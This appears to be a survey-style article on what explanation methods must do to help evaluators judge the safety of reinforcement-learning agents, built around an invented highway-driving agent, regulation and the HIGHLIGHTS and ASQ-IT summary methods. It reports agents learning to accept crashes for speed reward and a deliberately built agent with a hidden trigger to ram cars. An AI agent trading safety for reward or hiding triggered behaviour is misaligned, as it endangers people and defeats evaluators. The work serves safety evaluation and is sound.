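# Requirements for explanation methods in evaluating safety-critical reinforcement-learning agents

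## Reinforcement-learning agents and why evaluators want explanations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over thousands or millions of attempts, it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, steer drones and cars, move robot arms and control industrial systems. In most recent work, the agent's decision rule is a neural network, and nobody can tell what a network will do just by reading its weights.

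That becomes a practical problem when the agent is to drive on a real road or run a real plant, because somebody has to judge beforehand whether it is safe enough. The most readily available evidence is the agent's average score in testing, but this is weak evidence of safety, more because it is an average than because the agent uses a neural network. Explanation methods are one attempt to provide better evidence. They take an agent and produce a description, meant for people, of how it behaves or how it works inside.

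### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function that scores each action in each state. The agent chooses actions using its policy, $\pi$, which either names one action for each state or gives every action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$.

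A good move may pay off only later, so training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ usually lies a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The Q-value is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

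$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

An agent that knew the best achievable Q-values could act well just by picking the action with the highest one. It has to learn them by trial and error. In Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, the agent acts, sees the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and corrects its old estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

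Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best Q-value in the next state is 6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The reward and the next state then give a new estimate of $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, and a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 moves the old estimate from 5 to 5.14. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. In both cases, a table with one row per state is impractical for all but very small problems, so a neural network replaces it.

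### An invented highway agent

The running example is a hypothetical agent that drives a car on a multi-lane highway. Any results given for it are illustrative. At each step, the agent observes 25 numbers, five features for each of five vehicles (its own and the four nearest ahead). The features are whether the vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in each of those directions. The agent then keeps its lane or moves left or right. A separate cruise control sets the speed. The agent is rewarded for progress along the road.

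The agent comes in two sizes, with 100,000 and 10 million parameters (adjustable weights). Each has an untrained copy with the same architecture but random weights. Evaluators can compare explanations of the trained and untrained networks to check whether an explanation reflects anything the agent learned.

The set-up resembles a real simulator, HighwayEnv. Its documentation page, Farama's *Highway*, describes a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles, a reward for speed and for keeping right, and a reward of −1 for a collision. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the simulator so that gradients can pass through it. Their agent observes the same five-by-five table of numbers and has two more actions than the invented agent, faster and slower.

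If each of the twenty-five numbers could take only ten values, there would be $10^{25}$ possible observations, even though the input is very small compared with a camera image. No test programme will cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Adding a cost for harm

Reward alone gives a designer one dial for everything. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, a cost, that measures harm separately. For the highway agent the cost could be 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form of the problem:

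$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $c$ is the cost and $d$ is the safety limit. A common way to solve this problem is to train the agent on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, raising the weight $\lambda$ while the expected cost is above $d$ and lowering it when the expected cost is below $d$.

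*SGPC* (2026), a paper on training under safety limits, defines separate Q-values for reward and cost, which differ only in the signal they add up. In a made-up example, the highway agent is behind a slow lorry. Going left has a reward Q-value of 8.2 and a cost Q-value of 0.03, while keeping lane has 7.9 and 0.002. An agent that considers only reward would go left, gaining 0.3 in expected reward but accepting fifteen times the expected collision cost. An evaluator would want to see this trade-off, which the agent's action alone does not reveal.

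The limit $d$ applies to an expectation, so it is looser than it may sound. Ignoring the discount, a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one crash per hundred episodes (an episode is one complete run), and the crashes may all come from a single kind of merge that the agent gets wrong every time. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a plant that must not overheat, where the constraint keeps average violations low over many episodes but does not rule out any particular violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts this kind of constraint with two others, which require the agent to respect the limit at every step or to stay safe for a whole run with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Designers can also limit the average cost in the worst few per cent of runs.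 According to Kushwaha and colleagues, every-step limits are much harder to learn, and designers often enforce them with a separate filter that overrides unsafe actions. Evaluators therefore learn little from the claim that an agent meets its safety constraint unless they know which kind of constraint it is.

### Why a high average reward does not show safety

An agent's return can rise even as it becomes less safe. In Rachum and colleagues' simulator, a collision subtracts 1 point and each step at top speed adds 0.4, so two and a half fast steps offset the collision penalty, although a crash also ends the episode and with it all later reward. During training, the agent first learned to slow down and hold the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over four million steps. Then, with the learning algorithm still working correctly, it learned to speed up. It crashed more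 often, but the reward for speed more than made up for the crashes.

A policy with high average return can be unsafe even when the reward is not badly weighted. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) studied CartPole, a standard toy problem where the reward covers the safety condition completely. The agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns reward for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. The researchers took six policies with near-maximal average return, all based on decision trees rather than neural networks, and ran a verifier that tracks every state the policy could reach from any permitted start. It could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps. The verifier is conservative, so a missing proof does not mean that a policy fails, but the researchers found actual failing episodes for two of the policies. For one of those two, only 12 of 100 million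 sampled starting states led to failure. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had roughly one chance in 8,000 of hitting such a state.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes to be confident that an agent fails less often than once in $1/\epsilon$ episodes (about three times that for 95% confidence, if none of them fails). Their simulated humanoid, rewarded for standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained for 300,000 episodes, and a tester would need more than that to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

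Testers can find failures more efficiently by choosing difficult starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues chose them with a failure predictor trained on earlier, less capable versions of the agent. In the median case, they found a humanoid failure with 3,100 times fewer episodes. This works only if the final agent fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that methods of this family deliberately produce many failures, which may be dangerous outside a simulator. No sampling method helps if the scenarios are too narrow. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the field's silent failures the policy that looks robust because its testers reused the training scenario.

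A reward function can also leave out outcomes that matter. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. Of the nine for which it could calculate both totals, seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, though the comparison is unfair to one that came from a racing game. An outcome with no term in the reward function doesn't affect the total, so if passenger comfort is missing, violent braking isn't penalised. The practice seems to have changed slowly. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that the safety term in driving rewards is commonly just a penalty at the moment of collision, which leaves near misses unpenalised, and *Beyond Scalar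 Rewards* (2026) still criticises the habit of combining conflicting aims into one number. A separate cost signal helps with omissions only if its designers included the missing outcome in it.

Harm can also occur long after the action that caused it. All six CartPole policies passed a check of the first 10 steps, the most that an earlier verification study had covered. When König and colleagues retrained policies on the failures they found, they had to start from states several steps before each violation, because no action can save the pole once it is falling. The highway agent might change lanes into a gap that closes 50 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that collision would count for about half a per cent of its full weight in the Q-value of the lane change. Explaining the last action before the crash would not help much either if all three actions were bad by then.

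### What kind of explanation

Safety engineers usually ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) sketch one for learning agents. They distinguish a hazard, a potential source of harm, from an accident, the harm that results when the hazard is not controlled well enough. They also ask how far people can understand the agent's decision-making mechanisms. In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) add the needs of operators, who have to trust the system without knowing how it works, and investigators, who have to find the fault after an accident.

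A formal proof of safety, where available, is better evidence than any explanation. König and colleagues obtained proofs for decision trees on another toy task, but such a proof needs a known model of the environment, and on CartPole their verifier ran out of memory before reaching 200 steps. Evaluators of a large network in traffic must rely mostly on testing, and they cannot learn from a failure rate alone which situations to worry about. A description such as "the agent moves left when the gap ahead closes, even with a car alongside" would identify one such situation, and although the description might be wrong, testers could check it.

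Explanation methods differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they cover. A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, such as why a car went left at a particular moment. A policy summary, also called a global explanation, describes how the agent behaves across many states. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, regard descriptions of long-term behaviour as critical for judging an agent's overall competence. Rachum and colleagues give an example of why explaining single actions is not enough. A music service plays the same song for 10% of all requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so explaining any one choice would not reveal the fault, which exists only in the pattern. A highway agent would have the same kind of fault if each of its lane changes were defensible but it changed lanes three times as often as it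 should.

A second choice is whether to explain a finished network or to build a policy that people can read, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. With a readable policy, evaluators inspect the same policy that drives the car. With a finished network, they often rely on a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the network. Milani and colleagues warn that evaluators are then reading an approximation, not the original policy. A surrogate tree that matches the highway agent in 99 states out of 100 could still mispredict the agent's action in the state that leads to a crash.

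Methods also differ in the access they need. Black-box methods feed the highway agent its 25 numbers, record which of the three actions it takes, and work from those records. The same procedure runs unchanged on the small network, the large one, and a competitor's agent whose weights are secret. Other methods read the network's internal activations, the numbers that its hidden units pass to one another between observation and action. These methods need the weights, and they have far more to read in a network of 10 million parameters than in one of 100,000, even though both networks have the same 25 inputs and three possible actions.

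## Drawing up the list of requirements

Before choosing among these methods, an evaluator has to decide what the method must do. No standard list of requirements exists. Researchers have published several lists, usually at the start of a paper that presents a new method, and regulators have written guidance on explanation that mostly defers discussion of reinforcement learning. The lists overlap enough to merge into one, but a method is unlikely to do well on every requirement because some of them conflict.

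### Researchers' lists

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) give the list of requirements written most directly for safety. They want a method to describe the agent's policy across the state space, which they consider especially important for people who don't know reinforcement learning. They also want explanations of particular steps, easily readable wording, and fidelity tests that compare the explanation with the agent's policy. Finally, when an attacker deliberately disturbs the agent, the explanation should show how the agent's decisions change and where it is vulnerable.

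Shefin and colleagues concluded that no existing tool met all five requirements, then presented their own, which estimates reward and risk separately and shows both on a graph of the agent's behaviour. A list that leads up to a new method deserves some suspicion, mostly for what it leaves out, and this one doesn't cover network size or untrained networks. Still, they raise a serious complaint, that no earlier method explicitly showed how an agent keeps to a safety constraint or breaks it.

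At DeepMind, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, started from a different worry, which was that engineers rarely use explanation methods at all. Their five demands apply to the method more than to the explanations it produces:

- Grounded: the explanation uses terms that mean something to outsiders, such as "car alongside" instead of "unit 212 is high". This may take extra labelled data.
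- Flexible: the method can produce descriptions of many forms (categories, graphs, text) and ideally works with any kind of input, output and network architecture.
- Minimally interfering: building and running the explanation affects the agent's own training and operation as little as possible.
- Scalable: once engineers have a solution, they can easily apply it to a network of any size.
- Faithful: the description is accurate. The gold standard is a causal model of the agent, which people can check by intervening on it.

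Roy and colleagues wanted little interference because engineers are unlikely to adopt a method that hurts performance. Safety evaluators also need their test results to remain valid. If using the method means retraining the highway agent, every earlier test result is for a different agent. Roy and colleagues' definition of scaling covers whether engineers can apply the method to a larger network, but for safety evaluation it should also require that the evaluator can use the output. A method might run easily on the 10-million-parameter agent but produce a description a hundred times as long as the one for a smaller agent.

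Roboticists use "scale" in a different sense, to mean the size of the task. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) lists three extra requirements for robotics: real-time explanations during live operation, the ability to handle large continuous inputs and outputs, and the ability to handle large datasets. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) built a surrogate for a network that docks a vessel using five controls. They did so because SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for scoring how much each input contributed to an output, can be too slow for real-time use or can explain only single decisions. The highway agent's task is the same for both of its networks, so a method could meet these requirements and still fail on the larger network.

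Other lists cover how researchers judge explanations. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), most work relies on fidelity, comprehensibility and preferability (whether people like the explanation), and the more systematic frameworks suit supervised learning, where a model makes one prediction at a time. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an overwhelming preference for measuring fidelity and performance, and a neglect of tests with people. Researchers who do recruit people commonly ask them to rate the explanation instead of measuring what it helps them do. The first paper classifies fidelity as a user-centred criterion and the second as an alternative to human-centred evaluation, but in either case an evaluator can't assume that anyone has tested a published method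 on people doing a real task.

### A gap in the published lists

An explanation method for large networks should summarise behaviour across many situations, stay usable as the network grows, and give a different result for a trained network than for an untrained one. No published list appears to include all three requirements.

The nearest candidate is *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022). Hammersborg and Strümke trained agents to play chess on 4×5 and 6×6 boards, then used probes to find out which chess concepts the networks represented. They identify network size as a practical obstacle to probing. They calculate that probing AlphaZero, DeepMind's much larger chess program, means fitting 2,304 variables for each layer on as many as 500,000 positions. They used small boards partly to avoid this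 much computation.

Surprisingly, two of the four concepts (having more pieces than the opponent and having a checkmate available) were already detectable in the 6×6 agent at the start of training. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the network's size and its skip connections (shortcuts that carry the input past some layers) let it represent these concepts "even in an untrained state". They report this as an observation about one agent, not as a requirement for explanation methods. Their probes also reveal what information a network holds, but do not summarize how the agent behaves.

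An evaluator therefore has to assemble the three requirements from separate sources. Combining them is worthwhile because a method can easily meet any one alone. A summary that lists the most common traffic situations would scale perfectly and read well, but it would be much the same for an untrained network. A careful study of individual neurons might distinguish the trained small network from its untrained copy, but require too many resources for the large one.

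### What assurance bodies and regulators ask

*Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance page for the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, is organised around what needs explaining, when and for whom. What needs explaining includes the network, the learning algorithm and the logic of the whole system, which for the highway agent would include the separate cruise control. Ward expects developers to need mainly global explanations, with some local ones for edge cases, and end users to need local ones. The page does not mention reinforcement learning, and some of its advice needs adapting. For example, it suggests using explanations to find gaps in the training data, but a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data by acting. Ward also sets no tests or pass marks.

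Bragg and Habli, whose safety case does concern reinforcement learning, discuss explanation for an agent that keeps learning after deployment. They ask how such a system could update its own safety case and explain its choices. This adds a condition that the other lists take for granted, that the explanation must describe the agent currently in use. An explanation describes one version of the weights, so if the highway agent keeps learning on the road, the evaluator's explanation starts to go out of date as soon as the agent is deployed.

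Aviation regulators have gone into more detail. In a 2021 draft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defined explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The draft also allowed for cases in which developers cannot explain the system well enough and need other safeguards. EASA's 2024 concept paper treated explanations for development and for analysis after operation as part of technical assurance, and explanations for people using the system as part of human factors. The paper covered AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and only an initial set of techniques.

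Reinforcement learning has since entered EASA's guidance, but not yet its proposed rules. The agency published its first regulatory proposal in November 2025, presenting it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September the agency had still not responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A new issue of the concept paper, published in June 2026, extends to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. When nobody is on board to read a live explanation, the explanations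 made before approval and after an incident matter more.

The EU AI Act neither exempts reinforcement-learning agents nor sets separate rules for them. Obligations depend on what a system is for and how risky that use is, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out. Safety components count as high-risk in transport and other critical infrastructure, and in products such as surgical robots. Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The article does not specify an explanation method or a test of whether an explanation is accurate.

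Those high-risk obligations do not apply yet. The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). In June 2026 the EU Council gave final approval to a package of amendments. Negotiators agreed that the high-risk obligations would apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

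According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the amendments also exempt machinery from direct application of the Act and let the Commission add requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery regulation instead. Cars and aircraft were already treated similarly. The Act's requirements would therefore apply to the highway agent mainly through vehicle-approval rules, as regulators add them to those rules.

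### The working list

Seven requirements cover most of what these sources ask for. The requirement for a summary comes from Shefin and colleagues and from Ward's global explanations, and the requirement that safety violations be visible comes from Shefin and colleagues' criticism of earlier methods. Nearly all the sources ask for faithfulness. Usefulness to readers combines readability with grounding, which comes from Roy and colleagues, as do scaling and little interference. Hammersborg and Strümke's 6×6 agent shows why a comparison with an untrained network is needed.

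| Requirement | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Draw states from the whole test set and count how many the description covers | Large gaps, or gaps that the description does not mark |
| Visible safety violations | Train some agents with known unsafe habits, mix them with sound ones, and look for the habits in the explanations | The explanation of an unsafe agent omits its habit, or sound agents attract just as many warnings |
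| Faithfulness | Compare the actions that the explanation predicts with the agent's actions in new states. Change the inputs that it presents as important and watch the agent | Too many mismatches, either overall or near a safety limit, or no more effect than from changing inputs at random |
| Use to readers | Give people like the intended readers the evaluator's real task, some with the explanation and some without | Those with the explanation do no better, however much they like it |
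| Scaling | Run the method on the small and the large network, recording computing time, human hours, length and faithfulness | At the size that will go on the road, the method exceeds the budget or the explanation becomes unreadable or less faithful |
| Difference from an untrained network | Run the method on the trained network and on copies with random weights | Neither a reader nor a score can reliably tell the results apart |
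| Little interference | Train and run several agents with the method and several without it | Reward falls or cost rises by more than the usual variation between training runs, or the method explains a different network from the one that will drive |

This list omits some demands from the published lists. Analysis under attack is one way to find safety violations, so that requirement already covers it. An evaluator with one agent and one question has little need for flexibility. Real-time explanation matters only if somebody will read it during the drive. Local explanations are useful once a summary has revealed a troubling situation, and essential after an accident, but they can't replace the summary.

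Evaluators should set numerical thresholds for "too many" and "large" before they run the tests, with separate thresholds for dangerous situations. If states near a safety limit make up 2% of the test set, an explanation that matches the agent in 99% of all test states could still be wrong about half of the states near the limit.

The usual fidelity test needs a similar adjustment. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. The larger the drop for a given number of removals, the more faithful the explanation. Removing the features marked as unimportant should change performance little. But a test that measures only reward can miss what the evaluator cares about. Hiding the car alongside might barely change the highway agent's average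 reward while greatly raising its collision cost, so the evaluator should record both.

It also matters who runs the tests. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) notes that people can manipulate perturbation-based explanation methods to give misleading results. A developer who wants approval has a motive to present the most reassuring explanation, even without intending to deceive. Tests with readers are just as necessary. Rachum and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether explaining patterns of behaviour improves people's decisions in safety-critical work.

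### Where the requirements conflict

Roy and colleagues reviewed the main families of explanation methods and argued that each one fails to meet at least one of their five requirements.

| Family | Demands it meets | Demands it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Using the network's raw activations as they are | Minimal interference, scaling, faithfulness | Grounding, flexibility |
| Attribution, including saliency maps | Minimal interference, and scaling where the method is automatic | Flexibility, and in some cases faithfulness. Methods that aim for faithfulness, such as LIME, cover one decision at a time and are expensive to scale |
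| Networks built around human concepts | Grounding, faithfulness | Minimal interference, with limits on flexibility and scaling |
| Reverse-engineering neurons and circuits | Minimal interference, and faithfulness at best | Scaling, grounding, flexibility |
| Decoders, including probes | Grounding, flexibility, scaling, minimal interference | Faithfulness |

These judgements date from 2022 and are based on the literature, without any head-to-head experiment. The one on reverse-engineering is probably the most out of date. Roy and colleagues objected that understanding a handful of neurons took many human hours. Sparse autoencoders have since automated part of that work, though people still have to check what the resulting features mean.

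Decoders look good on every requirement except causal faithfulness. Suppose a probe reads "gap on the left is closing" from the highway agent's activations. Roy and colleagues distinguish two ways that report could be faithful. It is correlationally faithful if the agent behaves as though the gap were closing, and causally faithful if changing the report to "gap is open" would make the agent behave as though the gap were open. An ordinary decoder can't pass the causal test because its output doesn't feed back into the agent. It shows that the information is present in the network, but the agent may not be using it.

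Roy and colleagues see similar problems in post-hoc analyses of behaviour, which would include many policy summaries. How much this matters to an evaluator depends on what the summary claims. Testers can check a claim about behaviour, such as "the agent moves left when the lorry ahead is slow", by watching the agent. But to check a claim about causes, such as "the agent moves left because the lorry is slow", they need an experiment that changes only the lorry's speed.

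Engineers can get a stronger guarantee by building the explanation into the agent. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) does this by putting a masking network in front of a chess-playing network. The masking network hides parts of the position, and a penalty during training pushes it to hide as much as possible. The playing network never receives the hidden parts, so the visible parts show what information it can use. However, the two networks have to train together, and heavier masking usually makes the playing network less accurate. An earlier estimate put the training needed for full-size chess at about 12 million games, so Hammersborg and Strümke instead trained a new, masked network to imitate an existing player.

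The guarantee then applies to the imitation. If the highway agent were imitated in this way, the evaluator would have a strong guarantee about a network that nobody plans to put in a car, unless the developer deploys the masked version and tests it from scratch. Even for the imitation, the guarantee is a little weaker than it sounds, because the masking network receives the whole board as input, and the parts it shows could in principle carry information about the parts it hides.

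Readability also conflicts with completeness simply because complete explanations can be very long. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions along every path has 1,024 endings, already too many to read. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this for shields (filters that override unsafe actions) by replacing one large tree with a hierarchy of small ones. The researchers plan to shorten the explanations further by focusing on the states the trained agent visits most. That would suit a reader who wants to know what the shield normally does, but it is risky for an evaluator because failures can occur in states the agent rarely visits, as they did with CartPole.

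Any summary that uses averages carries the same risk. Suppose a summary of the highway agent groups 500 merging situations together. The expected collision cost is 0.002 in 499 of them and 0.9 in the other. The group's average is about 0.004, which looks harmless. Showing the worst value in each group as well as the average would expose the problem, but it would make the summary longer and more alarming, and some of the alarms would be errors in the cost estimates.

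### How the evaluator's question changes the weights

According to Ward, a project might need explanations to account for accidents after they happen, for legal reasons, or to predict the system's behaviour in advance because an accident would be unacceptable. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* likewise separates tests for people debugging an agent from tests for people working alongside one. A method can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

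Approval concerns future drives, so the summary and the visible safety violations matter most, and missed dangers matter more than false alarms. An evaluator should not add up marks across the seven requirements, because an explanation could then make up for being inaccurate by being pleasant to read. Faithfulness and the difference from an untrained network work better as conditions that a method must meet before the other requirements are considered. If an explanation is the same for a network that has learned nothing, it is no evidence of what the trained network has learned, and its other qualities hardly matter.

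Developers who are debugging can be much less strict, because they can check each hint in the simulator. If a method suggests ten faults in the highway agent and only three are real, they lose some time checking the other seven and fix the three. Interference also matters less, since they will retrain the agent anyway. They do need the method to be quick, because they will run it again after every round of training, and they are more likely than a regulator to want details of the network's internals.

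An accident investigator has one recorded drive and needs a faithful local explanation of it. The explanation has to cover the exact checkpoint that was in the car and start well before the crash, at the lane change that left the agent with no good action. A method that interferes with the agent may be the best choice here if the developer built it in from the start and the evaluators approved the agent in that form, because the investigator can then read a record of what the agent was using at the time. A policy summary becomes important again when the investigator decides whether to recall the other cars running the same policy.

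## Summarising behaviour with example episodes, written text and scores

The simplest way to summarise an agent is to show people some of its recorded driving. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) defines such a summary as $k$ clips, each of $l$ consecutive states and the agent's actions in them. People will only watch a few clips, so what they learn about the agent depends mostly on which ones they see. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm chooses clips using the agent's own Q-values, while the ASQ-IT system lets the reader ask for them. Two newer approaches don't use clips. In the first, SySLLM, a language model writes a description of the recordings. The second, a behaviour measure, reduces one pattern of action to a number.

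### Clips chosen by the agent's Q-values

Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published HIGHLIGHTS in 2018, and researchers still use it as the standard comparison for new summaries. It relies on state importance, an idea that Saulières traces back to work by Clouse in 1996. A state is important if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot of future reward:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

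Suppose a car is alongside the highway agent on its right. The agent's Q-values are 8 for moving left, 7 for keeping lane and −10 for moving right, so the importance is $8 - (-10) = 18$. On an empty road the Q-values are 8, 7.9 and 7.5, and the importance is only 0.5.

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *From Actions to Words*, describe how the algorithm builds a summary from these numbers:

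1. Run the agent in a simulator and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
2. Once the summary is full, compare each new state with the least important one in it. If the new state is more important, it takes that place.
3. Keep the states and actions around each chosen state, so that the viewer sees a short clip instead of a single frame.

This procedure tends to fill the summary with near-copies. Suppose the summary has room for two clips and already holds a merge with importance 18 and a lorry ahead with importance 6. The agent then reaches a similar merge with importance 17. Since 17 is more than 6, the new merge replaces the lorry and the viewer sees two merges. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares a new state only with the most similar state in the summary. Since 17 is less than 18, the second merge stays out and the lorry remains. However, a new kind of situation still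 enters only if it has higher importance than the most similar state in the summary, and someone has to define similarity between two lists of 25 numbers. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep the set of $k$ clips that is most diverse as a whole.

Other versions change the importance formula. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), Amitai and Amir use the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. The state with a car on the right then scores only 1, because the agent has two good actions. With cars on both sides and Q-values of 8, −10 and −10, the state would score 18 under either formula. The newer formula seems better suited to busy roads, where some action is nearly always disastrous and the original formula would rate most states as important.

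Viewers may not understand why they are watching a particular clip. The score of 18 comes from a move to the right that the agent did not make, and the clip shows only a car moving left without incident. Sequeira and Gervasio noticed that people sometimes failed to see which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to show, especially when behaviour changed quickly. Later methods add some of the missing information. Saulières describes CoViz, which compares the outcome of the agent's action with that of an alternative. Septon and colleagues combine the clips with reward decomposition, which separates the Q-value into one part for each reward, so a viewer could see the agent trading safety for speed.

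Clips also have to be long enough to include the cause of what they show. Sequeira and Gervasio place the chosen moment in the middle of a clip of length $l$, with $(l-1)/2$ steps on either side. An 11-step clip therefore begins five steps before the important state, and would miss the agent's mistake if it was a lane change 50 steps earlier.

Milani and colleagues note that importance scores tend to pick out extreme behaviour, in states where some actions are much worse than the best one. This is partly an advantage for safety work because evaluators want to see those states, although they give a poor idea of ordinary driving. However, HIGHLIGHTS scores importance using the agent's own Q-values, so it can only find dangers that the agent has learned to recognise.

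Suppose the highway agent never met a stationary car in training, and one is now parked in the left lane. Accurate Q-values would be −10 for left, 7.9 for keeping lane and 7.5 for right, which gives an importance of 17.9. But the agent values the state as if the road were empty, at 8, 7.9 and 7.5, so it steers into the parked car. HIGHLIGHTS gives the state an importance of only 0.5 and leaves it out of the summary. The summary may also omit the moments just before impact, because every action is bad by then, and Q-values of −9.8, −10 and −10 give an importance of 0.2. HIGHLIGHTS can include this crash only if the agent's Q-values reflect the danger while the agent can still avoid it.

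A separately trained risk estimate would avoid relying on the agent's own judgement. Comparing two agents with Amitai and Amir's summaries can also help, because these show the states in which the agents choose different actions. If a second agent had learned about parked cars, it would choose differently and the summary would show the state. If both agents had trained on the same traffic, though, probably neither would have learned about parked cars.

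### Clips chosen by the reader

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets evaluators who already suspect a problem search for it instead of waiting for an algorithm to select it. The evaluator uses drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and can add a constraint on what happens in between. The system then plays matching clips from a library of recorded episodes. It needs only a simulator in which to run the agent, and no access to the agent's weights, Q-values or rewards. The paper tests the system on a highway simulator.

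The menus contain simple true-or-false statements about a state, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". A person who knows the domain has to choose these statements and write code that checks them. The system turns each query into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. A reader might ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind a car at some point, and finishes in lane 4:

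$$(\text{lane 1} \wedge \text{behind}) \wedge F\,\neg\text{behind} \wedge F\,G\,\text{lane 4}$$

$F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from then on". The system scans each recording forwards until it finds where a match ends, then backwards to find where that match began. It reads a recording at most twice, so the search is fast. Over ten test queries, the search took about 0.2 seconds on average, less time than translating the query or producing the video. The highway menus allow 30,000 different queries.

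In their first user study, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people with no special training and excluded two who finished implausibly fast. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants matched queries to videos and to written descriptions in six multiple-choice questions, each with four options. They did better than chance on all six, and about 90% answered correctly on four of them. Nearly all the mistakes came from mixing up positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or misunderstanding the constraints. When asked what was missing, participants mostly wanted to specify the agent's speed and its distance from other cars, which a safety evaluator would also want to specify.

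The second study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a fault. The researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students tried to work out the trigger, eight with ASQ-IT and five with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They first watched two videos of the fault and proposed explanations, then checked those explanations with their assigned system. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users.

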